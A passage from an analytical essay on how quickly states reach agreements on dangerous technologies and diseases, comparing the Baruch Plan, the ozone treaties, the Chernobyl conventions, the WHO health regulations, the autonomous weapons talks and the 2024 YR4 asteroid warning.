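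Some differences make cooperation easier in the laboratory than among states. The players read the rules beforehand and had no reason to doubt that the threatened loss was real. The computer reported every contribution accurately, so nobody had to inspect anything. Ten people who speak the same language are also easier to coordinate than nearly two hundred governments. Other differences make cooperation harder in the laboratory. States can offer payments, impose sanctions and negotiate for months, and they know who broke the last agreement. Anonymous students who meet once have none of these advantages. A collapse of cooperation in the laboratory therefore shows that fear of catastrophe may not be enough by itself, but it doesn't show that states would fail when they have these other advantages.

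The threshold games also leave out the event that matters most in the worked example, when one player learns halfway through that she alone has found something that would pay her 6 and cost someone else 10. Players in these games already know the danger and their own place in it when they make pledges, so the pledges are closer to ad hoc talks than to a pre-agreed arrangement. To compare the two, researchers could let some groups agree on a ban, with a fine for breaking it, before the computer names the finder, and let other groups agree only afterwards. By varying the fine, they could also see whether players keep an early promise when the fine is less than the 6 they would gain by breaking it.

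## Agreements reached after the danger was seen

States have several times begun negotiating over a dangerous technology or disease only after seeing what it could do. The dates of those talks give rough values for the terms in the inequality *N* + *S* ≤ *W*. The time from the alarm to an agreed text approximates *N*, the negotiating time. The wait until the text takes legal effect covers only part of *S*, the set-up time, because a treaty can be in force for years before any inspectors are hired.

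| Case | Danger clear | Agreement | In force | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | August 1945 | None; talks failed in December 1946 | Never | A few memoranda by scientists and advisers |
| Ozone: Vienna Convention | June 1974 | March 1985 (10 years 9 months) | September 1988 | Joint research since 1977 |
| Ozone: Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987 (13 years 3 months) | January 1989 | The Vienna Convention and rival draft protocols |
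| Chernobyl: notification convention | April 1986 | September 1986 (5 months) | October 1986 | Guidelines of 1985 |
| Chernobyl: assistance convention | April 1986 | September 1986 (5 months) | February 1987 | Guidelines of 1984 |
| SARS: health regulations | March 2003 | May 2005 (2 years 2 months) | June 2007 | Regulations of 1969, under revision since 1995 |
| COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement | January 2020 | May 2025 (5 years 4 months) | Not yet | The 2005 regulations, but no draft treaty |
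| Autonomous weapons | About 2013 | None; decision to draft in November 2026 (about 13 years) | Not yet | A framework convention of 1980 |

Each starting date is the date of a public warning that governments could hardly have missed. In the cases that began with an accident or an outbreak, the emergency ended before governments agreed on new rules, so the rules could help only with the next one. The Chernobyl reactor stopped releasing large amounts of radioactivity within about two weeks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared SARS contained in July 2003 and the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023. Ozone is the only case in the table where states finished a binding agreement in time to limit the danger that had prompted it.

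### The atomic bomb

In 1944, before there was an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating over its control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Governments signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test, so it contained nothing about the new weapon.

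After Hiroshima, the procedural steps went quickly. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. That same month, the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan by March.

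The consultants thought inspection alone could not stop a state from making bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use, including research on weapons. National power plants would receive "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases. The scheme relied on openness and shared security rather than immediate punishment, and therefore on Soviet cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out in its history of the report.

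President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made the plan harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and by preventing members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect them. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. States would destroy their weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, domestic courts would punish violators, and the veto would stay.

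Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and didn't require the United States to give up its bombs until late in the process, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then pulled out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret.

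Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

Neither leadership wanted a deal badly enough, either. Historians think that Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945 and unlikely to accept any form of control. The Americans had a monopoly that they expected to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium to catch up soon, and people in Washington joked about the Soviets' lack of technical ability. In terms of the inequality, these officials greatly overestimated *W*. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan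 and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and in 1957 states founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. That description fits Oppenheimer's group better than it fits the negotiators. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had for the talks and, like the Soviet side, continued them for propaganda. They still find it significant that such radical ideas became official policy. A frightening technology and a recent war had made the ideas respectable, and some hard-headed defenders of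 national power supported them, although many of those supporters withdrew once it became clear what they would have to give up.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a lot of muddled policymaking. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He then spent months fighting over the veto, which his critics thought irrelevant because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe do not believe that better policymaking would have saved the talks, because they think several causes were each strong enough to make them fail. Success would probably have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity.

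The case closely resembles the worked example in which one state has found a technique and knows it. Nobody was behind a veil of uncertainty in 1946. Bohr's talks would have begun earlier, but little uncertainty remained even by 1944, because the Americans knew they were ahead and Soviet spies knew about the project. To take advantage of real uncertainty about who would get the bomb, the states would have had to reach an agreement before the war, when relations between them were very poor.

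For about four years the United States had something close to a safe first strike against the Soviet Union, and several generals and writers wanted to use it. Even Bertrand Russell called for America to threaten the Soviet Union with war. The government never attacked. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a war-weary public, moral objections and overconfidence about the American lead, and they add that better information about Soviet progress might have made war more likely. Better information would therefore not necessarily have led the two sides to cooperate.

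### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFC sprays within several years. Negotiations on a treaty began only in 1982, under the UN Environment Programme.

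The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict sprays as they had, while the European Community preferred a production cap that its factories could easily meet. Neither side would compromise, so the Vienna Convention they signed in March 1985 committed them to do research and exchange information, but not to make any cuts. They also asked the Environment Programme to keep working on a protocol that would set limits, and aimed to finish it by 1987.

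Eight weeks later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. The finding came too late to prompt the convention. It may have helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987 after nine months of formal talks. But scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left it out of their discussions.

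The ozone agreement looks like a success for ad hoc cooperation only if the count starts in 1985, when a shocking discovery was followed by binding limits about 28 months later. Governments had already been preparing for years on the strength of a theory from 1974, and the slow build-up of the damage gave them time to do so. When the discovery came, delegates already had a forum, a deadline and two rival drafts.

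The protocol also contained several of the devices supported by the models in the previous section. Countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they could tighten the limits later by a qualified majority without negotiating a new treaty. This is close to signing first and deciding how much to do after learning the facts. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The treaty took effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no large producer had to fear acting alone.

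### Five months after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Every other agreement in the table took much longer.

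After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, IAEA experts wrote two sets of non-binding guidelines. The first, issued in 1984, covered how states could help each other in a nuclear emergency. The second, issued in 1985, covered which events states should report and what information they should provide. When government experts met in Vienna in the summer of 1986 to draft the two treaties, they could turn much of this material into treaty language, and they finished both texts in four weeks.

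The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force quickly because it needed only three states. It was to take effect thirty days after three had agreed to be bound, and three did so on the day it was adopted. A treaty among three countries protects very few people, but the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

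The conventions also required little of states. They must notify others of an accident that could release radioactive material across a border and affect another country's safety, but they did not accept inspection of their reactors or common safety standards. The drafters made reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, which avoided the subject most likely to divide the superpowers. The notification convention is near the top of the first section's table of arrangements, one step above a contact list.

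Negotiators can therefore work very quickly when experts have already done the technical drafting and the obligations are light. The five months this agreement took are weak evidence that states could agree on intrusive controls as quickly. The fastest ad hoc agreement on record was also partly prepared in advance, since its drafting began years earlier.

### SARS and COVID-19

When a new form of pneumonia appeared in southern China in November 2002, the International Health Regulations of 1969 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China had no duty under them to report the disease, later named SARS, and did not tell WHO about it until February 2003. WHO's members had asked for a revision of the regulations in 1995, but progress was slow until the global alert of March 2003. They adopted new regulations in May 2005. Governments must now report any event that may constitute an international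 health emergency, whatever its cause, including a previously unknown disease, within 24 hours of assessing it.

WHO's 1946 constitution also made the legal side easier. It lets the organisation's assembly adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not object within a set period, whereas most treaties bind only the governments that ratify them. States had therefore agreed on a fast way to make rules decades before they knew which rules they would want.

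Scientists had cooperated during the outbreak, before the new regulations. Within days of the alert, WHO had linked eleven laboratories, and a month later they confirmed that a new coronavirus was the cause. They didn't need a treaty because every government wanted the answer and none lost anything by sharing the work. The intervals in the table therefore overstate how long states take to cooperate on steps that nobody has reason to resist.

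COVID-19 led to a more ambitious treaty and much slower talks. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but its members did not decide to negotiate a treaty until December 2021. They missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot sign it until members finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and other products that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, notes that members had been unable to agree on the annex since July 2025.

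Countries where new diseases are likely to emerge want to be guaranteed a share of the resulting products before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries want fast access and worry about burdening research. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposed systems. Under the African countries' "federated model", the country that supplies a pathogen keeps control of the material and raw data, and users accept binding obligations early. The European Union's "hybrid model" would link existing laboratories and databases, with looser and more varied terms of access. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, and identifiers that let people trace a sample and the data derived from it.

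In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable obligations. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that rigid contracts applied from the earliest stages of research could drive companies and scientists to bypass the system. In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year. After another round of negotiations in September, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

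Fearon's bargaining model predicts that governments will stall in this way when they negotiate a long-lasting agreement and no emergency is under way. The veil of uncertainty helps little here because each government knows whether it has a vaccine industry, even though none knows where the next pandemic will start. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, has urged negotiators to settle for a system that works and improve it later, rather than design a perfect one.

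When a two-week round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target for completing the text. If members meet it, the text will have been completed more than seven years after the alarm. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

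### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium on them, and in 2014 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss them in Geneva. States designed the convention, which dates from 1980, so that they could add a protocol when a new kind of weapon concerned them. It already has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers.

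In September 2026, an expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on AI weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states then proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

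However, the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block the rest. Their conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but it did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty or decide whether the instrument would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Ninety-eight states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

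The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are reasonable, but the talks have already failed by the standard of the warning interval, because armies are using such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East and the earliest possible text is still two years away.

Some observers want states to negotiate outside the consensus forum. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1996 and had a treaty fourteen months later, but without the United States, Russia or China. Although a landmine treaty can still spare many civilians without those countries, a similar treaty would do little against a weapon whose main danger comes from the powers that don't join.

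### Why some talks were quick

Starting from an existing draft saved time after Chernobyl, after SARS and in the ozone talks. The COVID-19 negotiators had no draft and took more than twice as long as the negotiators after SARS. But a draft cannot make governments consent. Their consent was still needed after Oppenheimer's group wrote a thorough plan in about two months, and after the autonomous weapons experts agreed on elements before the November conference.

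Having few parties also helps only to a limited extent. A handful of companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs, so an agreement among those countries' governments covered most production. The atomic talks depended on even fewer parties, essentially two, and failed completely. When an agreement depends on two rival states and one refuses, no other party can make up for the refusal.

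How much the parties must give up seems to matter more. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1986 that it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so it could expect to sell the replacements. Governments that agreed to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl gave up only the option of keeping quiet about them. By contrast, vaccine makers may lose revenue under the pathogen-sharing annex, and in 1946 neither superpower knew of anything that could replace the bomb.

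The clearest difference between the cases is whether military advantage was at stake. The two rows in the table that concern weapons are the only ones without an agreed text. Blinding lasers are an exception, since members of the same weapons convention banned them in 1995, under the same consensus rule, before armies had used them widely. But armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. It would be much harder to persuade a government to renounce a weapon that might decide a war, and a dangerous discovery of the "safe first strike" kind would be such a weapon.

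The speed of an agreement also depended on how much states were promising. The conventions agreed in five months created duties to notify and a framework for help, while Baruch wanted binding powers over an industry that both superpowers considered vital. These cases do not show whether military subjects or heavy commitments slowed states down, because the two tended to occur together. The difference may not matter much for planning, because protection against a technological vulnerability would probably involve both.

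In these cases, *N* was about five months when the agreement imposed a light duty and a draft was ready, and several years when it redistributed money or power. Bostrom's scenarios allow days.

### Waiting for a shock

Someone who trusts ad hoc cooperation could reply that these negotiations followed shocks that were too small. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studies how states rebuilt international order after great wars, notably in 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that a major war destroys the old arrangements and leaves one state far stronger than the others. Because that state knows its lead will shrink, it may accept limits on its power, through institutions that give weaker states a voice, if they agree to an order that will still suit it after it has declined. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations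 after the Second. On this view, the sort of global governance that Bostrom wants may become attainable after a catastrophe, even if it is unattainable in calm times.

Ikenberry's cases show that states can accept after a disaster what they would have refused before it. They give less support for leaving the planning until afterwards, because Allied officials wrote much of the postwar order while the war was still going on. They settled the rules for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in July 1944, and drafted the outline of the UN that autumn. The war made states willing to cooperate, and officials had the texts ready when it ended.

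The atomic talks also took place when, on Ikenberry's account, a dominant power should have been most willing to restrain itself. The United States did offer to give up its monopoly, but on terms that Moscow found unacceptable. Ikenberry can explain the failure to agree, because he argues that democracies make more credible promises of restraint, and the institutions that lasted mostly tied the United States to other democracies. If he is right, agreement will probably be hard to reach if the next dangerous discovery divides a democracy from an autocracy.

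Larger shocks also do not reliably bring faster agreement. WHO's members adopted new regulations 26 months after the alert about SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people. COVID-19 killed millions, but members took 64 months to adopt an agreement in response, and it is still incomplete. The comparison is imperfect because the later treaty was more ambitious, but the number of deaths was clearly not the main influence on the pace.

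Governments can learn from a disaster only if they are still working after it. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, while Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15 per cent. Some disasters may be terrible enough to move governments but still leave them able to act. A terrorist's destruction of one city with an easily made bomb might be one. If the method were public, though, others could use it within weeks, well before negotiators working at the pace of 1986 had finished. With a pathogen that spreads by itself, the first release could cause the whole catastrophe. Agreements drafted in advance would be useful after the bombing, but only protection already in operation would help against the pathogen.

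### Weaknesses of the record

Six dangers are too few to separate the effects of drafts, numbers, costs and military rivalry. They are also not independent, since most of the negotiations ran through the UN system and the same few great powers were important in nearly all of them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented atomic case is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore look for mechanisms, such as the quarrel over stages, and put less weight on the final result. The same caution applies to the quick agreements, since the Chernobyl conventions might have taken years under a different Soviet leader in 1986.

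Whether a response counts as slow or fast can depend on the starting date. The Chernobyl conventions took seven and a half years if the count starts at Three Mile Island. The autonomous weapons talks have lasted about twelve and a half years since the first informal meeting in Geneva, but the figure would be much shorter for a critic who thinks the danger became serious only when armies used such weapons in large numbers. Historians also tend to remember dangers that led to a treaty or a dramatic failure, and to write less about threats that governments handled quietly or never negotiated over.

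No recorded case involves a vulnerability that could have destroyed civilisation by default, though one that did destroy it would have left nobody to record it. The atomic bomb came closest, but the difficulty of building one delayed even the Soviet Union by four years and kept individuals from getting the weapon. Diplomats failed to reach an agreement in 1946, even though they had far more time than they would have had if a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery.

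## Standing arrangements when the event came

Preparing early saves time only if states keep their promises when the danger arrives. Several standing arrangements have now been used in the kind of event their drafters had in mind, and one has been in place for half a century without such an event.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty | When the event came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations: reporting | An outbreak that meets two of four criteria | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it | WHO learned of COVID-19 from other sources first |
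| Health regulations: travel | A health emergency | Restrict travel no more than necessary | Nearly a third of states went beyond WHO's advice in 2014; most took travel measures early in 2020 |
| Asteroid warning | Impact probability above 1% for an object over 10 metres | Warn all UN members | The warning went out within three days |
| Asteroid mission planning | Probability above 1% within 50 years for an object over 50 metres | Start planning missions | Space agencies met and decided to wait |
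| Montreal Protocol | None; the ban on CFCs is permanent | Make no CFCs, and report production | Illegal emissions rose for years, then fell after scientists exposed them |
| Nuclear notification convention | A release that could cross a border and affect another state's safety | Notify at once | Japan reported in 2011; nobody reported a release in 2017 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | A victim's request and a Security Council decision | Assist the victim | No state has ever asked |

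### Reporting an outbreak

Under the health regulations that WHO's members adopted after SARS, a country must notify WHO of an event if its officials judge that the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, or it is likely to provoke restrictions on travel or trade. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, countries must automatically notify WHO of four diseases: smallpox, polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

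Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces in its amended form, also requires them to report any health measures they have taken in response. Officials assess an event by its effects rather than its cause, so the drafters did not have to describe unknown dangers in advance. Negotiators could use the same approach for dangerous technologies. But the 24 hours start only when the assessment ends, so a government can delay its report by taking longer to assess the event.

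According to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO may also use reports from other sources, so it does not have to wait for the government. In an average month, its monitoring picks up about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to some 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments.

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs how this system performed. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health authorities sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown origin, and a Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning. WHO heard about the outbreak on 31 December by three routes, none of them a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask for information, the outbreak-monitoring site ProMED carried a translation of the article, and WHO's office in China noticed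 a public bulletin from Wuhan. WHO asked for formal verification on 3 January, and Chinese officials briefed it that day on 44 cases. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, and a complete genome of the virus was public by 11 January.

The world had an official warning six days after the Wuhan notices. This was fast, mainly because of journalists, an automated search of news sites and a neighbouring health agency. The notification duty contributed little to the speed, but it was still useful because it gave WHO a legal basis for demanding an answer.

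Chinese experts confirmed only on 20 January that people were infecting each other. Until then, WHO had said this was possible and recommended precautions for health workers. The Independent Panel thinks WHO could also have told governments to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people unless the evidence showed otherwise. The Panel contrasts the near-instant sharing of data online with the step-by-step verification and confidentiality that the regulations require.

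### After the alarm

The highest alert WHO could issue under the 2005 regulations was a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general declares one after hearing from a committee of experts, and the affected country may present its views to that committee. WHO first used this power on 25 April 2009, about two weeks after the first official reports of a new influenza. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, critics accused WHO of causing needless fear, and several member states did not follow its recommendations.

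In 2014 WHO drew the opposite criticism. Guinea reported Ebola in March, and WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. Later reviews suggested that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the outbreak's 11,000 deaths. The regulations had required every country to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks by the end of 2012, and *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* lists weak implementation as one of the causes of the epidemic. Setup (*S*) was still incomplete years after states had finished negotiating (*N*).

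The COVID-19 committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, which would make the declaration about eight days late. Most governments then took no concerted action until March, a much longer delay. WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

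The panel calls February 2020 a "lost month" and suggests that many governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The panel acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight, but governments had been warned, and a quicker declaration alone would not have prevented the delay. The regulations specify who declares an emergency, but WHO's recommendations in an emergency are not binding, so each government decides how to respond. Activation time, *A*, therefore has to include the weeks governments take to decide.

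Countries that had prepared at home generally used the warning better. After SARS, several governments in East and South-East Asia had set up clear chains of command for outbreaks, which they quickly adapted to the new virus.

### Closed borders and scarce masks

The regulations rest on a bargain, which *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes as a trade-off between early notification and limits on the damage to travel and trade. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export orders. In return for early notification, other countries promise not to make those losses larger than necessary. One of the four questions in the decision tool is whether the event is likely to provoke restrictions, so a government that answers yes is predicting restrictions against its own country.

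Other countries have repeatedly failed to do what they agreed to do. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) used government websites, travel sites and news reports to identify the rules each country applied to foreigners arriving from the affected region. WHO had advised against general travel bans. Of the 187 countries with usable data, 43 barred these travellers and another 15 imposed substantial conditions, so 31 per cent went beyond the advice or disregarded it. Australia and Canada were among the countries that refused entry. Only one of the 53 countries in WHO's European region refused entry, compared with 15 of 35 in the Americas.

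Some of these measures also gave poor protection. Afghanistan required a medical certificate showing that a traveller was free from Ebola, although symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of illness.

Fewer governments showed restraint in 2020. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, counted 11,431 travel measures worldwide that year. More than 60 per cent of WHO's members had adopted at least one before the emergency declaration, and about half closed their borders completely at some point. Between 25 and 33 per cent of countries took travel measures in the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014. These figures include health screening and travel advice, so they overstate how many governments broke a rule.

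It is hard to say exactly when a government breaks the rule. Article 43 lets countries go further than WHO recommends if their measures are no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection. With a new pathogen, nobody knows at first how much protection the alternatives would give. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* therefore proposes judging governments partly on whether they reached their decision through a proper procedure.

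WHO's advice may also have been wrong. Grépin and colleagues report that in early 2020 experts widely believed travel restrictions did not work, but evidence now supports some of them, especially quarantine combined with testing, if countries adopt them early and universally enough. Governments that ignored the advice were not necessarily foolish. A rule agreed before a crisis can rest on a mistaken belief, and states will then have good reasons to break it as well as selfish ones.

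Travel restrictions harm the country that reports an outbreak. South African scientists told the world about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that saw this could reasonably decide to spend longer on its next assessment before reporting. Rhymer and Speare count the lack of a clear penalty for ignoring the recommendations as a weakness of the regulations. WHO relies on peer pressure and public knowledge to get governments to comply.

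Governments also kept medical supplies for themselves. WHO warned in early February 2020 that masks and protective suits would arrive four to six months late, and by March manufacturers could meet only about 60 per cent of the need. By April, 75 countries had imposed controls on exports of medical supplies and medicines. In this case, states had never promised to share, so they broke no commitment by keeping supplies. The Independent Panel found no international system with large enough stockpiles or the power to regulate access to them.

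Research went much better. After the West African Ebola epidemic, governments and foundations had set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to fund vaccines. On 20 January 2020, ten days before the emergency declaration and with fewer than 600 known cases worldwide, it was already backing candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. The money and expertise were ready, and no country had to give up anything scarce for the work to begin.

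### The amended regulations

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm called the "pandemic emergency", a principle of solidarity and equity, and a mechanism for coordinating finance, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The new level responds to a real problem, since many governments in 2020 did not realise that WHO had already declared its highest level of alarm. But the amendments do not penalise countries for closing their borders, so the weakest part of the bargain is largely unchanged.

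The amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO. The United States opted out by formally rejecting the amendments. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, says a few others did the same, mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security, and calls their decision misguided. An opt-out rule binds willing countries quickly, but the countries that matter most can still reject the changes.

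Negotiators have still not finished the Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines, but the emergency procedures are in use again. After the Emergency Committee met in November 2026, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on the Ebola epidemic caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and called for better security and faster research.

### An asteroid warning in three days

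Two bodies that the UN endorsed in 2013 handle the threat of an asteroid impact. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), chaired by the European Space Agency (ESA), brings together space agencies to recommend what to do in space. If an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, IAWN must issue a warning, which the UN's space office passes to every member state.

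A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Todd Borzych, an American air force colonel on secondment to NASA, interviewed 36 experts and reviewed some 900 emails for his account of what followed, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). He says the first calculations gave the asteroid about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025, three centres working independently agreed that the chance had passed 1 per cent.

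IAWN issued its first real warning on 29 January, and the UN's space office sent it to member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and said an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. It also listed the regions at risk, which stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

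The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 26,000. An estimate can rise and then fall like this without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose, as a simplified example, that astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely, and that Earth is on the line. The chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost nothing.

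With a 1 per cent threshold, most warnings should turn out to be false alarms. The system's designers accepted this, partly because such warnings have been rare. Davide Farnocchia, a NASA orbit specialist, told IAWN (2025) at its February meeting that an object of this size should reach 1 per cent about once in 50 years. But two new telescopes could soon find near-Earth objects at about ten times the present rate. That may bring more warnings, and governments could eventually stop reading them.

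The system worked under some strain. Wildfires in January forced most of the orbit specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to evacuate and the laboratory to shut down a server, but Farnocchia kept the calculations going from Idaho. A new American administration that did not know the notification procedures took office a week before the asteroid crossed the threshold. Having three centres protected against the failure of any one. The network missed some chances. The astronomer who had reported the discovery did not learn of the asteroid's importance until mid-January, and by the time radar specialists discussed the asteroid, it was too far away for useful measurements.

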